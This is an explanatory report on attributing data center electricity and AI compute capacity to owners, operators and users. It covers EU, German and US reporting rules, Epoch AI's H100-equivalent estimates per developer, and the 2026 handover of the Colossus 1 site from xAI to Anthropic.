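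Companies will have to follow these rules for some time. By November 2025, the GHG Protocol was revising both the operational control approach and the leased-asset sections (GHG Protocol, 2025), and its working group discussed leased assets again on July 16, 2026 (GHG Protocol, *CS Full TWG Meeting 7*, 2026). On July 29, the GHG Protocol announced that it would merge its corporate standards with those of ISO. OneStop ESG, an industry news site, writes that this shelved the separate draft due in 2026, and that public consultation is now scheduled for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. The existing standards apply until then, according to Terrascope, which sells carbon accounting software.

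### Reporting duties in Europe

Governments can avoid most of this double counting by making one company report for each site. The EU regulation does this for data centers with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed IT power. Each year the operator reports the total energy the site uses and the energy its IT equipment uses, along with other indicators. The first reports were due in September 2024.

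A colocation operator reports the electricity used by the whole building, including its tenants' machines. The invented site would appear in the EU database once, with 876,000 MWh in total and 700,800 MWh for IT. The entry identifies the owner and operator and classifies the site as colocation, but does not name the bank or the cloud company. The operator can get the electricity figures from its own meters but needs the tenants' help with other indicators, such as the capacity of their servers and storage. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU, because the regulation makes the figures for individual sites confidential.

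Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, which took effect in November 2023, has a lower threshold of 300 kW of connected power. Operators report each year to a federal register. Since January 2024, operators that serve outside customers have also had to tell each customer how much energy per year is directly attributable to it.

The word "directly" is open to interpretation. In the earlier two-tenant example, tenant A's submeter recorded 50 MWh, and a proportional share of the overhead brought its total to 62.5 MWh. The submeter reading fits the word better, though 62.5 MWh is closer to what A's presence at the site requires. Either way, the statement goes to the customer, not the public. The customer gets a better number, but the customer and the operator can still both report the same electricity in scope 2.

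### Reporting duties in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began with voluntary pilots. It identified 196 companies operating data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). A company with ten sites in a region could therefore meet the request by describing one.

On November 27, the EIA proposed a national annual survey, Form EIA-872, for data centers with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year and total reporting costs of about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 per response. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the form still needs federal approval. The notice doesn't state whether the survey would be mandatory, though the agency's administrator told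 Congress in April that it planned a mandatory one, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The agency has reason to be careful about procedure because its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines, conducted under emergency authority, was halted after the industry sued, as the reporter Kearney notes.

Which sites must report depends on the definition of a facility as well as the threshold. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the proposed US survey covers dedicated buildings and clearly marked-off parts of buildings, together with their cooling and backup power. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling also count as facilities, so an operator would have little to gain from describing a large campus as a collection of small sites. The US threshold is based on the computing load a building can support, so a building designed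 for 1 MW of computers would be covered even with only 400 kW installed. The same building would fall below the EU threshold, which is based on installed equipment.

Congress has also added a count by the utilities that sell the electricity. According to a sponsor's fact sheet cited in Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026), the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would make utilities report electricity sold to data centers separately. 商傳媒 adds that the act has EIA revise Form 861, its annual questionnaire for utilities. President Trump signed the act on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026).

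The two forms will produce different totals. For the earlier campus with its own gas turbines, the utility would report 2,400 MWh of sales, while a survey of the site's consumption should show 2,700 MWh. Both figures could be correct. Comparing them could help EIA find sites that supply large amounts of their own electricity, as long as it can match a utility's customer to a facility.

State legislators disagree about who should report. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) collects bills as they stood on March 15, 2026. California's AB 1577 would make owners submit monthly figures on electricity, on-site generation and water. It defines a data center as a room or part of a room, but exempts facilities with less than 500 kW of installed IT capacity, so in a colocation building it is unclear whether "the data center" is the building or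 a tenant's hall. Colorado's SB26-102 would place the duty on operators, but only for a new site with a peak load above 30 MW or an existing site that adds that much, so an existing 80 MW site that didn't expand would not have to report. Groups of sites have a separate threshold of 60 MW.

| Rule | Who reports | Minimum size | Public names of occupants? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation 2024/1364 | Operator | 500 kW of installed IT power | No | In force since 2024 |
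| German Energy Efficiency Act | Operator, to the register and to each customer | 300 kW of connected power | No | Took effect in November 2023, customer duty in January 2024 |
| Form EIA-872 | Probably the operator, as in the pilots | 1 MW of IT design capacity | No, only aggregates | Proposed |
| Revised Form 861 | Utility | Depends on the revised form | Not part of the announced duty | Law signed; EIA must still revise the form |
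| California AB 1577 | Owner | 500 kW of installed IT capacity | No, only anonymized aggregates | A bill in March 2026 |
| Colorado SB26-102 | Operator | More than 30 MW of new peak load | Not in the bill's summary of the duty | A bill in March 2026, with first reports due in June 2028 |

Any survey also needs a list of companies to send it to. State planners in Texas who wanted to know about water use had no complete list of data center operators (Martin, 2026, *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*). Fewer than a third of companies answered a state survey on the subject (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). Similar nonresponse would be a serious problem for electricity totals, since a few very large sites can make up most of the load.

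### Counting meters or counting account holders

Ireland avoids the response problem by starting from the meters. Its Central Statistics Office gets readings from the company that runs the distribution grid and identifies the meters that serve data centers. It found that data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. If a data center changes owners, its meter stays on the list, so the series continues without a break.

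Many energy statistics instead sort electricity by the industry of the customer named on the account. Suppose a country does this, and the landlord of the invented site is a property company. The site's 876,000 MWh then belongs to real estate. One year the operator takes over the utility contract, and its industry code is data hosting. Nothing changes in the building, but the national figures do:

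| Industry | Before (MWh) | After (MWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 5,000,000 | 4,124,000 | −17.5% |
| Data hosting | 1,000,000 | 1,876,000 | +87.6% |
| Both | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 0 |

A reader of these statistics might conclude that data centers had nearly doubled their electricity use while landlords had become much more efficient. If the bank later leased the whole site and put the account in its own name, the same electricity would move again, this time to the finance sector. The problem is coarser in the US, where utilities report sales by broad classes such as commercial and industrial, and a data center can be counted in either without being identified.

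Meter lists miss some electricity use too. New sites are left out until someone adds them, and a bank's computer room inside an office tower may never be listed because the tower has one meter. Grid meters also don't record self-supplied electricity. For measuring a national trend, these problems seem smaller than those of relying on account holders' industry codes, since statisticians can estimate the missing sites and revise the list. But a meter list doesn't identify a site's occupants. If a rival replaced the AI developer at the hypothetical site, the Irish method would show no change unless the site's electricity use changed.

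### Whether to name the occupants

Researchers have had to work around the lack of occupant data. Golden and her coauthors wanted to measure how AI models affect the grid, but the places and dates of training are mostly secret, and they could verify training information for only four models. They relied mainly on model release dates, comparing areas around data centers with similar areas elsewhere. They estimate that wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected zone of PJM, a large grid region in the eastern US. The estimate depends on how well release dates indicate when and where the computers were busy. Hourly records for each occupant would show that directly.

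Even the standard estimates of total use depend on private sources. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, takes its input data from three market research firms. Occupant records would also show when one company had moved computing between sites, which Maksimov notes large users can do when prices change. Site meters alone would show a fall in one place and a rise in another, but not that the same company had caused both.

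Data center operators and their customers regard details about who uses electricity, where, and how much as proprietary. A rival could use an AI developer's electricity consumption to estimate how many chips it had and when it was expanding. Customers could use consumption figures in price negotiations, and some tenants don't want the public to know where they are. Publishing only combined totals reduces the risk but may not remove it. If a county's two data centers used 500,000 MWh together in a year, an operator that knew its own site used 300,000 MWh could work out that its competitor used 200,000 MWh, an average draw of about 23 MW.

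These are good reasons to delay or group the published figures, but weaker reasons to withhold occupants' identities from the government. A statistics agency could collect the identities in confidence and use them to remove double counting and track companies across sites. Maksimov proposes something similar for detailed site data, which EIA would anonymize and aggregate before release.

In the US, though, data collected this way would be of little use for taxing or regulating particular companies. EIA plans to protect the survey under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which limits the use of such data to statistical purposes. A tax collector or AI regulator that needed to know who occupied a hall would have to require that information under a separate law.

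## Converting power into compute and assigning it to owners and users

A submeter may show that an AI developer's halls draw 40 MW, but the amount of computing they can do with it depends on the chips inside. Converting power into computing capacity takes three steps:

IT power = site power ÷ peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

computing capacity = number of chips × each chip's performance relative to an H100

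Peak PUE is a site's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power.

### From megawatts to chips

In the invented 100 MW site, the developer's two halls account for 50 MW including overhead. At a peak PUE of 1.25, that leaves 40 MW for IT equipment. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a typical H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip. Networking and other IT equipment add about 14%, for a total of 1,454 watts per chip. If every server is running at its maximum, the two halls hold about 27,500 H100s.

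Other chips would give a different answer for the same 40 MW:

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 40 MW | Performance relative to an H100 | H100e in 40 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 926 W | 43,200 | 0.315 | 13,600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,454 W | 27,500 | 1 | 27,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 45,900 | 0.656 | 30,100 |
| Nvidia B200 (in a GB200 server) | 2,090 W | 19,100 | 2.53 | 48,400 |

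The A100's relative performance comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data. The Trainium2 row is less certain than the others because Amazon hasn't published official power figures. Each Trainium2 is about a third slower than an H100, but it uses so much less power that the halls could do slightly more computing with it. The halls could do far more with B200s, which is why Amazon's Trainium site in New Carlisle has less computing capacity than Colossus 2 despite its higher IT power.

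The calculation requires the maximum power the servers can draw, but a meter records only what they drew. If the developer's servers were at 80% of their maximum when they drew 40 MW, they would need 50 MW at full load, and the halls would hold 34,400 H100s instead of 27,500. An analyst with only a meter reading can't tell a large, partly idle fleet from a smaller, busy one.

Overhead adds another uncertainty when only the site's total power is public. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. A site with 100 MW of total power would have 83 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 and 71 MW at 1.4.

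The estimate of power per chip is better supported, because CoreWeave has published both its chip count and its power capacity. During 2024 it grew from 53,000 chips and 70 MW to 250,000 chips and 360 MW. The added 290 MW is 1,472 watts for each of the 197,000 added chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners. Virtually all of the added chips were H100s or the closely related H200s, and the result is within about 1% of the 1,454 watts calculated from server specifications.

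### What an H100-equivalent measures

Epoch AI (2026) defines H100e by peak performance on paper. It takes the number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides this by the same specification for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion.

An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format common in AI training. "Dense" means without sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance.

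Two easy mistakes can each double an estimate of compute capacity. The first is comparing a new chip's advertised speed with the H100's dense speed, because Nvidia usually advertises speeds with sparsity, which are double the dense ones. The second is taking product names literally. A GB200 is a "superchip" containing two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, which equal 126,500 H100 equivalents. Counting them as 50,000 superchips would give 253,000.

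H100e also leaves out memory and networking. The H100 and H200 have different memory specifications, as Epoch AI notes, but each counts as one H100e. This omission matters most for inference, the running of finished models, because a chip generating text often waits for data from memory or from other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that accounts for both memory and networking. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies the index to chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. For a developer that mostly serves agents, a count in H100e may therefore understate the benefit of replacing old chips.

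### Three records of the same chips

Epoch AI keeps separate records of AI chips by site, by owner and by user.

| Record | Chips counted under | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers | The site | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Many sites are missing, and the user is often unknown |
| AI chip owners | The company that owns the chips | Chip sales, analysts' estimates, capital spending | Includes chips that are not yet running |
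| AI chip users | The developer that has the use of the chips | Disclosed power, cloud spending, estimated shares of a parent company's chips | Covers five developers |

For the site record, researchers count the cooling units in satellite images, estimate how much heat each can remove, and use the total to estimate IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, which almost exactly matched a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an implausible 1.5 GW. Epoch AI now expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimates can be more accurate when it has several sources. For the Abilene campus, it had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

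Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the computing capacity that chip companies had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, the hub covered an estimated 46% of capacity in operation, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. The two percentages have different denominators, so the growth between them is only approximate. Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity isn't enough to determine which AI companies rent it or how much of it each one has.

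Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips from sales. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. It assigns Microsoft about 21% of the revenue, for example. It then corrects for large buyers' discounts. If buyers with half the market pay 10% less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1.056 times as many chips as the average dollar, so a buyer with 20% of the revenue would have about 21% of the chips.

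Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and warns against using its figures for financial analysis. It credits Colossus 2 to xAI (now part of SpaceX), although outside investors own part of it. Anyone who needs to know which firm legally owns the chips would have to check the contracts.

Chip sales also precede installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips totaling roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were running at that point if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

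Of the three records, the user record is closest to what most people mean by an AI company's compute. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. A ranking by ownership would therefore credit two of the largest AI developers with almost none of the chips they use.

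### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI has to combine several uncertain inputs, using the Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a random value for each input from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The central estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Some of the input ranges involve guesswork, and drawing more samples doesn't make those ranges more accurate.

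OpenAI is the simplest case because it disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI believes this is IT power but gives a 10% chance that it is total site power. The medians in its model imply about 894 H100e per MW. If the 1.9 GW is IT power, OpenAI had 1.70 million H100e. If it is site power with a PUE of 1.4, only 1,357 MW reaches the IT equipment, and the total is 1.21 million. The model also varies the rounding of the disclosed figure, its accuracy, and the delay between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first day of use. A longer delay means fewer of the chips running at the end of 2025 were the newest type.

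The power figure for Anthropic comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for more error in this figure and for the mix of chips, about half of which (by power) were probably Trainium2.

Spending gives another route to an estimate. Anthropic's spending on cloud computing was running at about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, at an estimated price of $1.95 per H100e for each hour:

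$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) = about 209,000 H100e.

The same spending-based approach puts OpenAI at 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with 1.74 million estimated from power. The two estimates use different evidence, so their agreement is reassuring, although the spending estimate has a wide interval (1.14–2.41 million).

The results for December 2025 are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

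| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The more detailed documentation has a slightly different estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000 with an interval of 587,000–787,000. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which would be between 38% and 51% of the chips running worldwide. OpenAI's estimate is higher than Google DeepMind's, but the difference is too small, given the intervals, to be sure which had more.

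Google DeepMind's interval is wide because Google rents out many of its chips and uses others for search, advertising and so on. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.42 million H100e in operation. Google has said that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes businesses' use of Gemini, DeepMind's own model. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

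0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.

Its 90% interval for DeepMind's overall share is 32–67%. Applied to 3.42 million H100e, that uncertainty alone gives a range of 1.1–2.3 million. This accounts for most of the interval in the table, so better satellite images of Google's data centers would hardly narrow it.

Meta had no cloud business in 2025, but its chips also run the systems that choose which posts and ads people see, so its AI lab's share of the compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for that share is 33–80%. SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because nearly all of its capacity was at two well-documented sites and SpaceX didn't begin renting them out until 2026.

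The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in what they include. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the computing involved, so Epoch AI counts that computing, which was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, as Anthropic's. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers without charging OpenAI for the computing, and Epoch AI leaves that capacity out. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%, to nearly 2.2 million H100e. Neither treatment is wrong, but a comparison of the two developers should use the same one for both.

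### Evidence since December 2025

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* and *Data Insights* list no newer set of estimates for the five developers. The documentation includes a partial update, which estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available in mid-2026, excluding any capacity it rents from others.

The newer evidence for Anthropic is in dollars. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Converting this into chips requires a price, and prices vary widely. Three-year rentals cost as little as $1.30 per H100e-hour in August 2025, and at that price $40 billion a year would rent 3.5 million H100e. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, from October 2026, for capacity of about 280,000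 H100e. That works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, which would reduce the total to 1.0 million. The true figure is probably between the two, but spending alone doesn't narrow the range much.

### Why a fixed conversion factor misleads

OpenAI's disclosures show that the ratio of compute to power changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, while its power capacity grew 9.5-fold.

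| End of year | Power (GW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | Power per H100e (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1.94 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1.55 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1.09 |

Applying the 2023 ratio to the 1.9 GW of 2025 would give 980,000 H100e, which is 44% too low. Applying the 2025 ratio to 2023 would give 183,000 H100e, which is 78% too high.

The chips that OpenAI added each year explain the fall in power per H100e. In 2024 it added 0.4 GW and 283,000 H100e, or 1.41 kW per H100e, which is close to the 1.45 kW that an H100 needs. In 2025 its new capacity averaged 0.96 kW per H100e, between the H100's 1.45 kW and the B200's 0.83 kW, which is consistent with a mix of the two. The 2023 average is high because the fleet still included A100s, which need about 2.9 kW per H100e. The fleet average therefore lags behind the newest chips, and it falls more slowly if a developer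 keeps its old ones.

The falling ratio in this series follows from assumptions about the chips, so it isn't independent evidence of better efficiency. Epoch AI calculated the H100e figures from the power figures, using Nvidia's sales to infer which chips OpenAI had. The spending method doesn't clearly confirm the decline, either. It gives 506,000 H100e for 2024, or 1.19 kW each, and almost the same ratio for 2025, 1.16 kW. But the 2024 estimate is probably too high, because 0.6 GW would power only about 413,000 H100e even if every chip were an H100, and few more efficient chips were in use that year. The estimate's interval of 297,000–773,000 includes that lower figure.

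Future capacity has the same problem. Anthropic has an agreement with Google and Broadcom for 5 GW of next-generation TPU capacity. At the 865 H100e per MW that Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, this would be 4.3 million H100e, but newer chips will probably do more with each watt. An analyst should convert each year's additions separately, using the chips that the site is likely to receive. (A tax per megawatt-hour also becomes a smaller tax per unit of computing as this ratio falls.)

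### Why the records can't be added together

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The site record lists them under New Carlisle and the owner record under Amazon. The user record includes them in Anthropic's total, because Amazon built the campus for Anthropic. Adding the three records together would count these chips three times, as 1.41 million H100e.

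Counting by a single role avoids this. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator and doesn't count tenants again. To keep all the information, an analyst can give each block of chips one row, with its site, owner and user in separate columns:

| Chips | H100e | Site | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 Trainium2 | 470,000 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic, perhaps with others |

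The H100e column can then be totaled by site, owner or user, and each chip counts once in every total.

Epoch AI's records cover different sets of chips, so subtracting one from another doesn't work well. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but only about 3.4 million were running. Subtracting DeepMind's 1.6 million from the 5 million would leave 3.4 million, apparently for cloud customers and Google's other products, but almost half of those would be chips that weren't running yet.

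Agreement between the owner record and the site record doesn't always confirm their figures. The owner record's figure for xAI comes from the site record's estimates for Colossus 1 and 2, so an error in those estimates would appear in both.

### Capacity and computation

Even a correct figure in H100e is a measure of what chips could do, not of what they did. When Epoch AI writes that a developer "uses" chips, it means that they are available to the developer, and it doesn't estimate how busy they are. The number of operations performed is

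operations = H100e × 1,979 trillion per second × seconds × utilization.

Utilization is the share of hours the chips are working, multiplied by the share of their peak speed they reach while working. At full utilization, the invented developer's 27,500 H100e would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the chips work 80% of the time and reach 40% of their peak speed, utilization is 32% and the total falls to 5.5 × 10²⁶. If a rival's 27,500 H100e worked 60% of the time at 30% of peak speed, they would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, a little over half as many.

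Both firms would have the same entry in a list of computing capacity. Their electricity use wouldn't show how much their actual computing differs either, because idle servers still draw a good deal of power. The cloud company and the developers would have to supply records of the computing work.

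## Updating the record when the occupant changes

When a data center gets a new user, anyone attributing its electricity or computing capacity to a firm needs the date of the change, which deal announcements rarely establish. In one well-documented case, xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own models, and Anthropic now uses it.

### The Colossus 1 handover

xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a dated timeline of the site. The first chips were running by August. By July 2025 there were about 230,000, made up of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. Epoch AI estimates the site's computing capacity at 276,000 H100e and its IT power at 340 MW.

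SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026. On May 6, Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity. Anthropic would get access to more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month", according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. By the time of the deal, xAI had moved its model training to the newer Colossus 2, as reported in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

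That phrase is the best public evidence for the handover date, but it is ambiguous. Epoch AI takes it to mean the month of May and assumes that Anthropic started on June 1. It could also mean within a month of the announcement, or by about June 6. Anthropic may have started earlier, since it announced higher usage limits for most paying subscribers on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). A careful record would therefore give a range of May 6 to June 6, which means xAI had the site for 125 to 156 days of 2026, or 34–43% of the year.

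### The price and the right to leave

SpaceX disclosed on May 20, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the three-year total at nearly $45 billion.

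In late May, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had not committed to a multiyear lease of Colossus. He called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could cancel afterward on 90 days' notice. On June 1, SpaceX amended its prospectus to add an initial three-month period before either company could give notice, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The two descriptions agree if Musk was counting to the earliest possible exit, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. If he meant that notice could come only after 180 days, the earliest exit would be about 270 days after the start.

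The Next Web calculates that, on the shorter reading, the deal was worth at most $7.5 billion without an extension. That is a sixth of the $45 billion reported in headlines.

The monthly price also covers chips at Colossus 2. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a later version of the prospectus, puts the capacity at about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, so around 100,000 must be at Colossus 2. Dividing the price equally among the chips would assign roughly $850 million a month to Colossus 1, but this is only a rough estimate because the chips are not equally valuable. The Next Web's article overstates the rent for Colossus 1 by giving it as the full $1.25 billion.

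The companies have since enlarged the deal. On September 30, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's own listing documents put the maximum value at $84.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the right to leave had changed too:

| Source of the terms (2026) | Monthly price | When either side can leave |
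|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first prospectus, May 20 | $1.25 billion after the ramp | On 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June 1 | $1.25 billion after the ramp | Notice from about August, exit by early November |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October | About $3.1 billion at full delivery, under two agreements | Notice from January and March 2027, exit by early April and the end of May |

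Payments seem to have risen before October. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Three months at the original price would have been $3.75 billion.

None of these figures shows which site has the added capacity or which of the two agreements covers Colossus 1. The evidence that Anthropic still uses the site is good but indirect. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's third-quarter AI revenue came partly from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic. Neither company can give notice before January. Google's deal with SpaceX is for nearly the same capacity as Colossus 1 has, but that is not evidence that Google has taken over that site's chips.

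### What the handover left in place

The 2026 acquisition gave the owner of Colossus 1's chips a new parent company, but the same firm kept using them. The Anthropic deal that year changed the user without changing the owner. A record with a single "company" column would list xAI, SpaceX and Anthropic in turn, making it look as though the site had three successive occupants.

SpaceX still describes itself as the owner and operator of both Colossus sites. It sells Anthropic a cloud service, and it presents the contract as a way to earn money from capacity it could later take back for its own AI work. SpaceX doesn't mention the utility account, the environmental permits or the grid connection in its description of the deal. These probably haven't been transferred, since a contract for cloud services gives no obvious reason to do so, but confirming this would require asking the utility and the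 permitting agency.

The physical evidence is stronger. In February 2026, satellite images showed a third substation connected to the building. On June 15, about two weeks after the assumed handover, Epoch AI found no major changes since February, apart from solar panels beside the facility. The chips, cooling and electrical connection appear to be the ones xAI had used.

The prospectus refers to X.AI Holdings Corp. before the merger and X.AI Holdings LLC after it. But an xAI subsidiary may hold the chips, the building or the utility account, and the merger may not have changed the name on any of them. The record should name both the legal entity that holds them, which a tax authority would want, and its parent, which a researcher comparing AI companies would want.

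### A mining site converted for an AI tenant

Colossus 1 kept the same machines when its user changed. A bitcoin mine that becomes an AI data center keeps its grid connection but not its machines.

The Helios site in Dickens County, Texas, has gone through several such changes. Argo Blockchain, a bitcoin mining company, opened it in 2022 and sold it that December to Galaxy Digital, a digital asset company, for $65 million. Argo still owned its mining machines, which stayed at the site under a two-year hosting agreement. In 2025, Galaxy leased the site in stages to CoreWeave for AI computing, eventually committing all 800 MW of power then approved for the site. Galaxy planned to deliver the first data halls in the first half of 2026.

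Bitcoin mining chips perform one kind of calculation and can't run AI models, so they count as zero H100e however much electricity they use. Converting a site from mining to AI can therefore raise its count from zero to several hundred thousand H100e with the same grid connection. An analyst who used the usual ratio of H100e to megawatts for the mining years would record AI computing capacity that didn't exist.

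The lease date would be a poor start date for CoreWeave's use because the leases were in place by August 2025, months before the first hall was due. The record needs a separate row for each phase and a row with no user for the construction period. The leased capacity is 800 MW of total power but 526 MW of IT load, and confusing the two would change the result by about half.

### Keeping a dated record

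These cases suggest a procedure that works for most sites:

1. Give each connection a permanent identifier. In most of Texas, an electric service identifier (ESI ID) belongs to the delivery point and stays the same when the customer changes. Great Britain has a similar number, the MPAN. Where the utility's number is secret, a researcher can create one and tie it to the substation and its coordinates. A site like Colossus 1, which gained substations over time, needs one code for the site and a separate code for each connection.
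2. Record the building owner, chip owner, operator, utility account holder and user separately. Give every role its own start and end dates, and list both the legal entity and its parent. If firms occupy different halls, add the hall.
3. Keep the date of signing apart from the date of access and the date of first use. Computing capacity moves to the new firm when it gets access, while electricity moves when its work starts to run.
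4. Attach a source and a confidence level to each entry. "High" could mean that a contract, filing or direct statement names the firm, "medium" that the entry depends on an estimate or on an incomplete statement, and "low" that the analyst has inferred it.
5. Get the meter and submeter readings for the hour of the handover.
6. When new information arrives, add an entry with the date on which it became known. Don't overwrite the old one.

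The last step matters because later filings can change the terms that an earlier claim relied on. A researcher who wrote in June that Anthropic could leave by November was right under the terms then on file. Someone who checks that claim in December against only the latest terms might think it was a mistake.

Here is how the record for Colossus 1 might look on December 5, 2026:

| Role | Firm | Start | End | Main evidence | Confidence |
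|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | xAI (parent is SpaceX from early 2026) | 2024 | Open | SpaceX | Medium |
| Chip owner | xAI (same parent) | August 2024 | Open | SpaceX, Epoch AI | High for the group, medium for the legal entity |
| Operator | xAI (same parent) | August 2024 | Open | SpaceX | High for the group |
| Account holder | Probably xAI or an affiliate | 2024 | Open | Inferred from its role as operator | Low |
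| First user | xAI | August 2024 | May 6 to June 6, 2026 | Epoch AI | High for the firm, medium for the end date |
| Second user | Anthropic | May 6 to June 6, 2026 | Open | Constellation Research, Cape Fear Advisors | High for the firm, medium for the start date |

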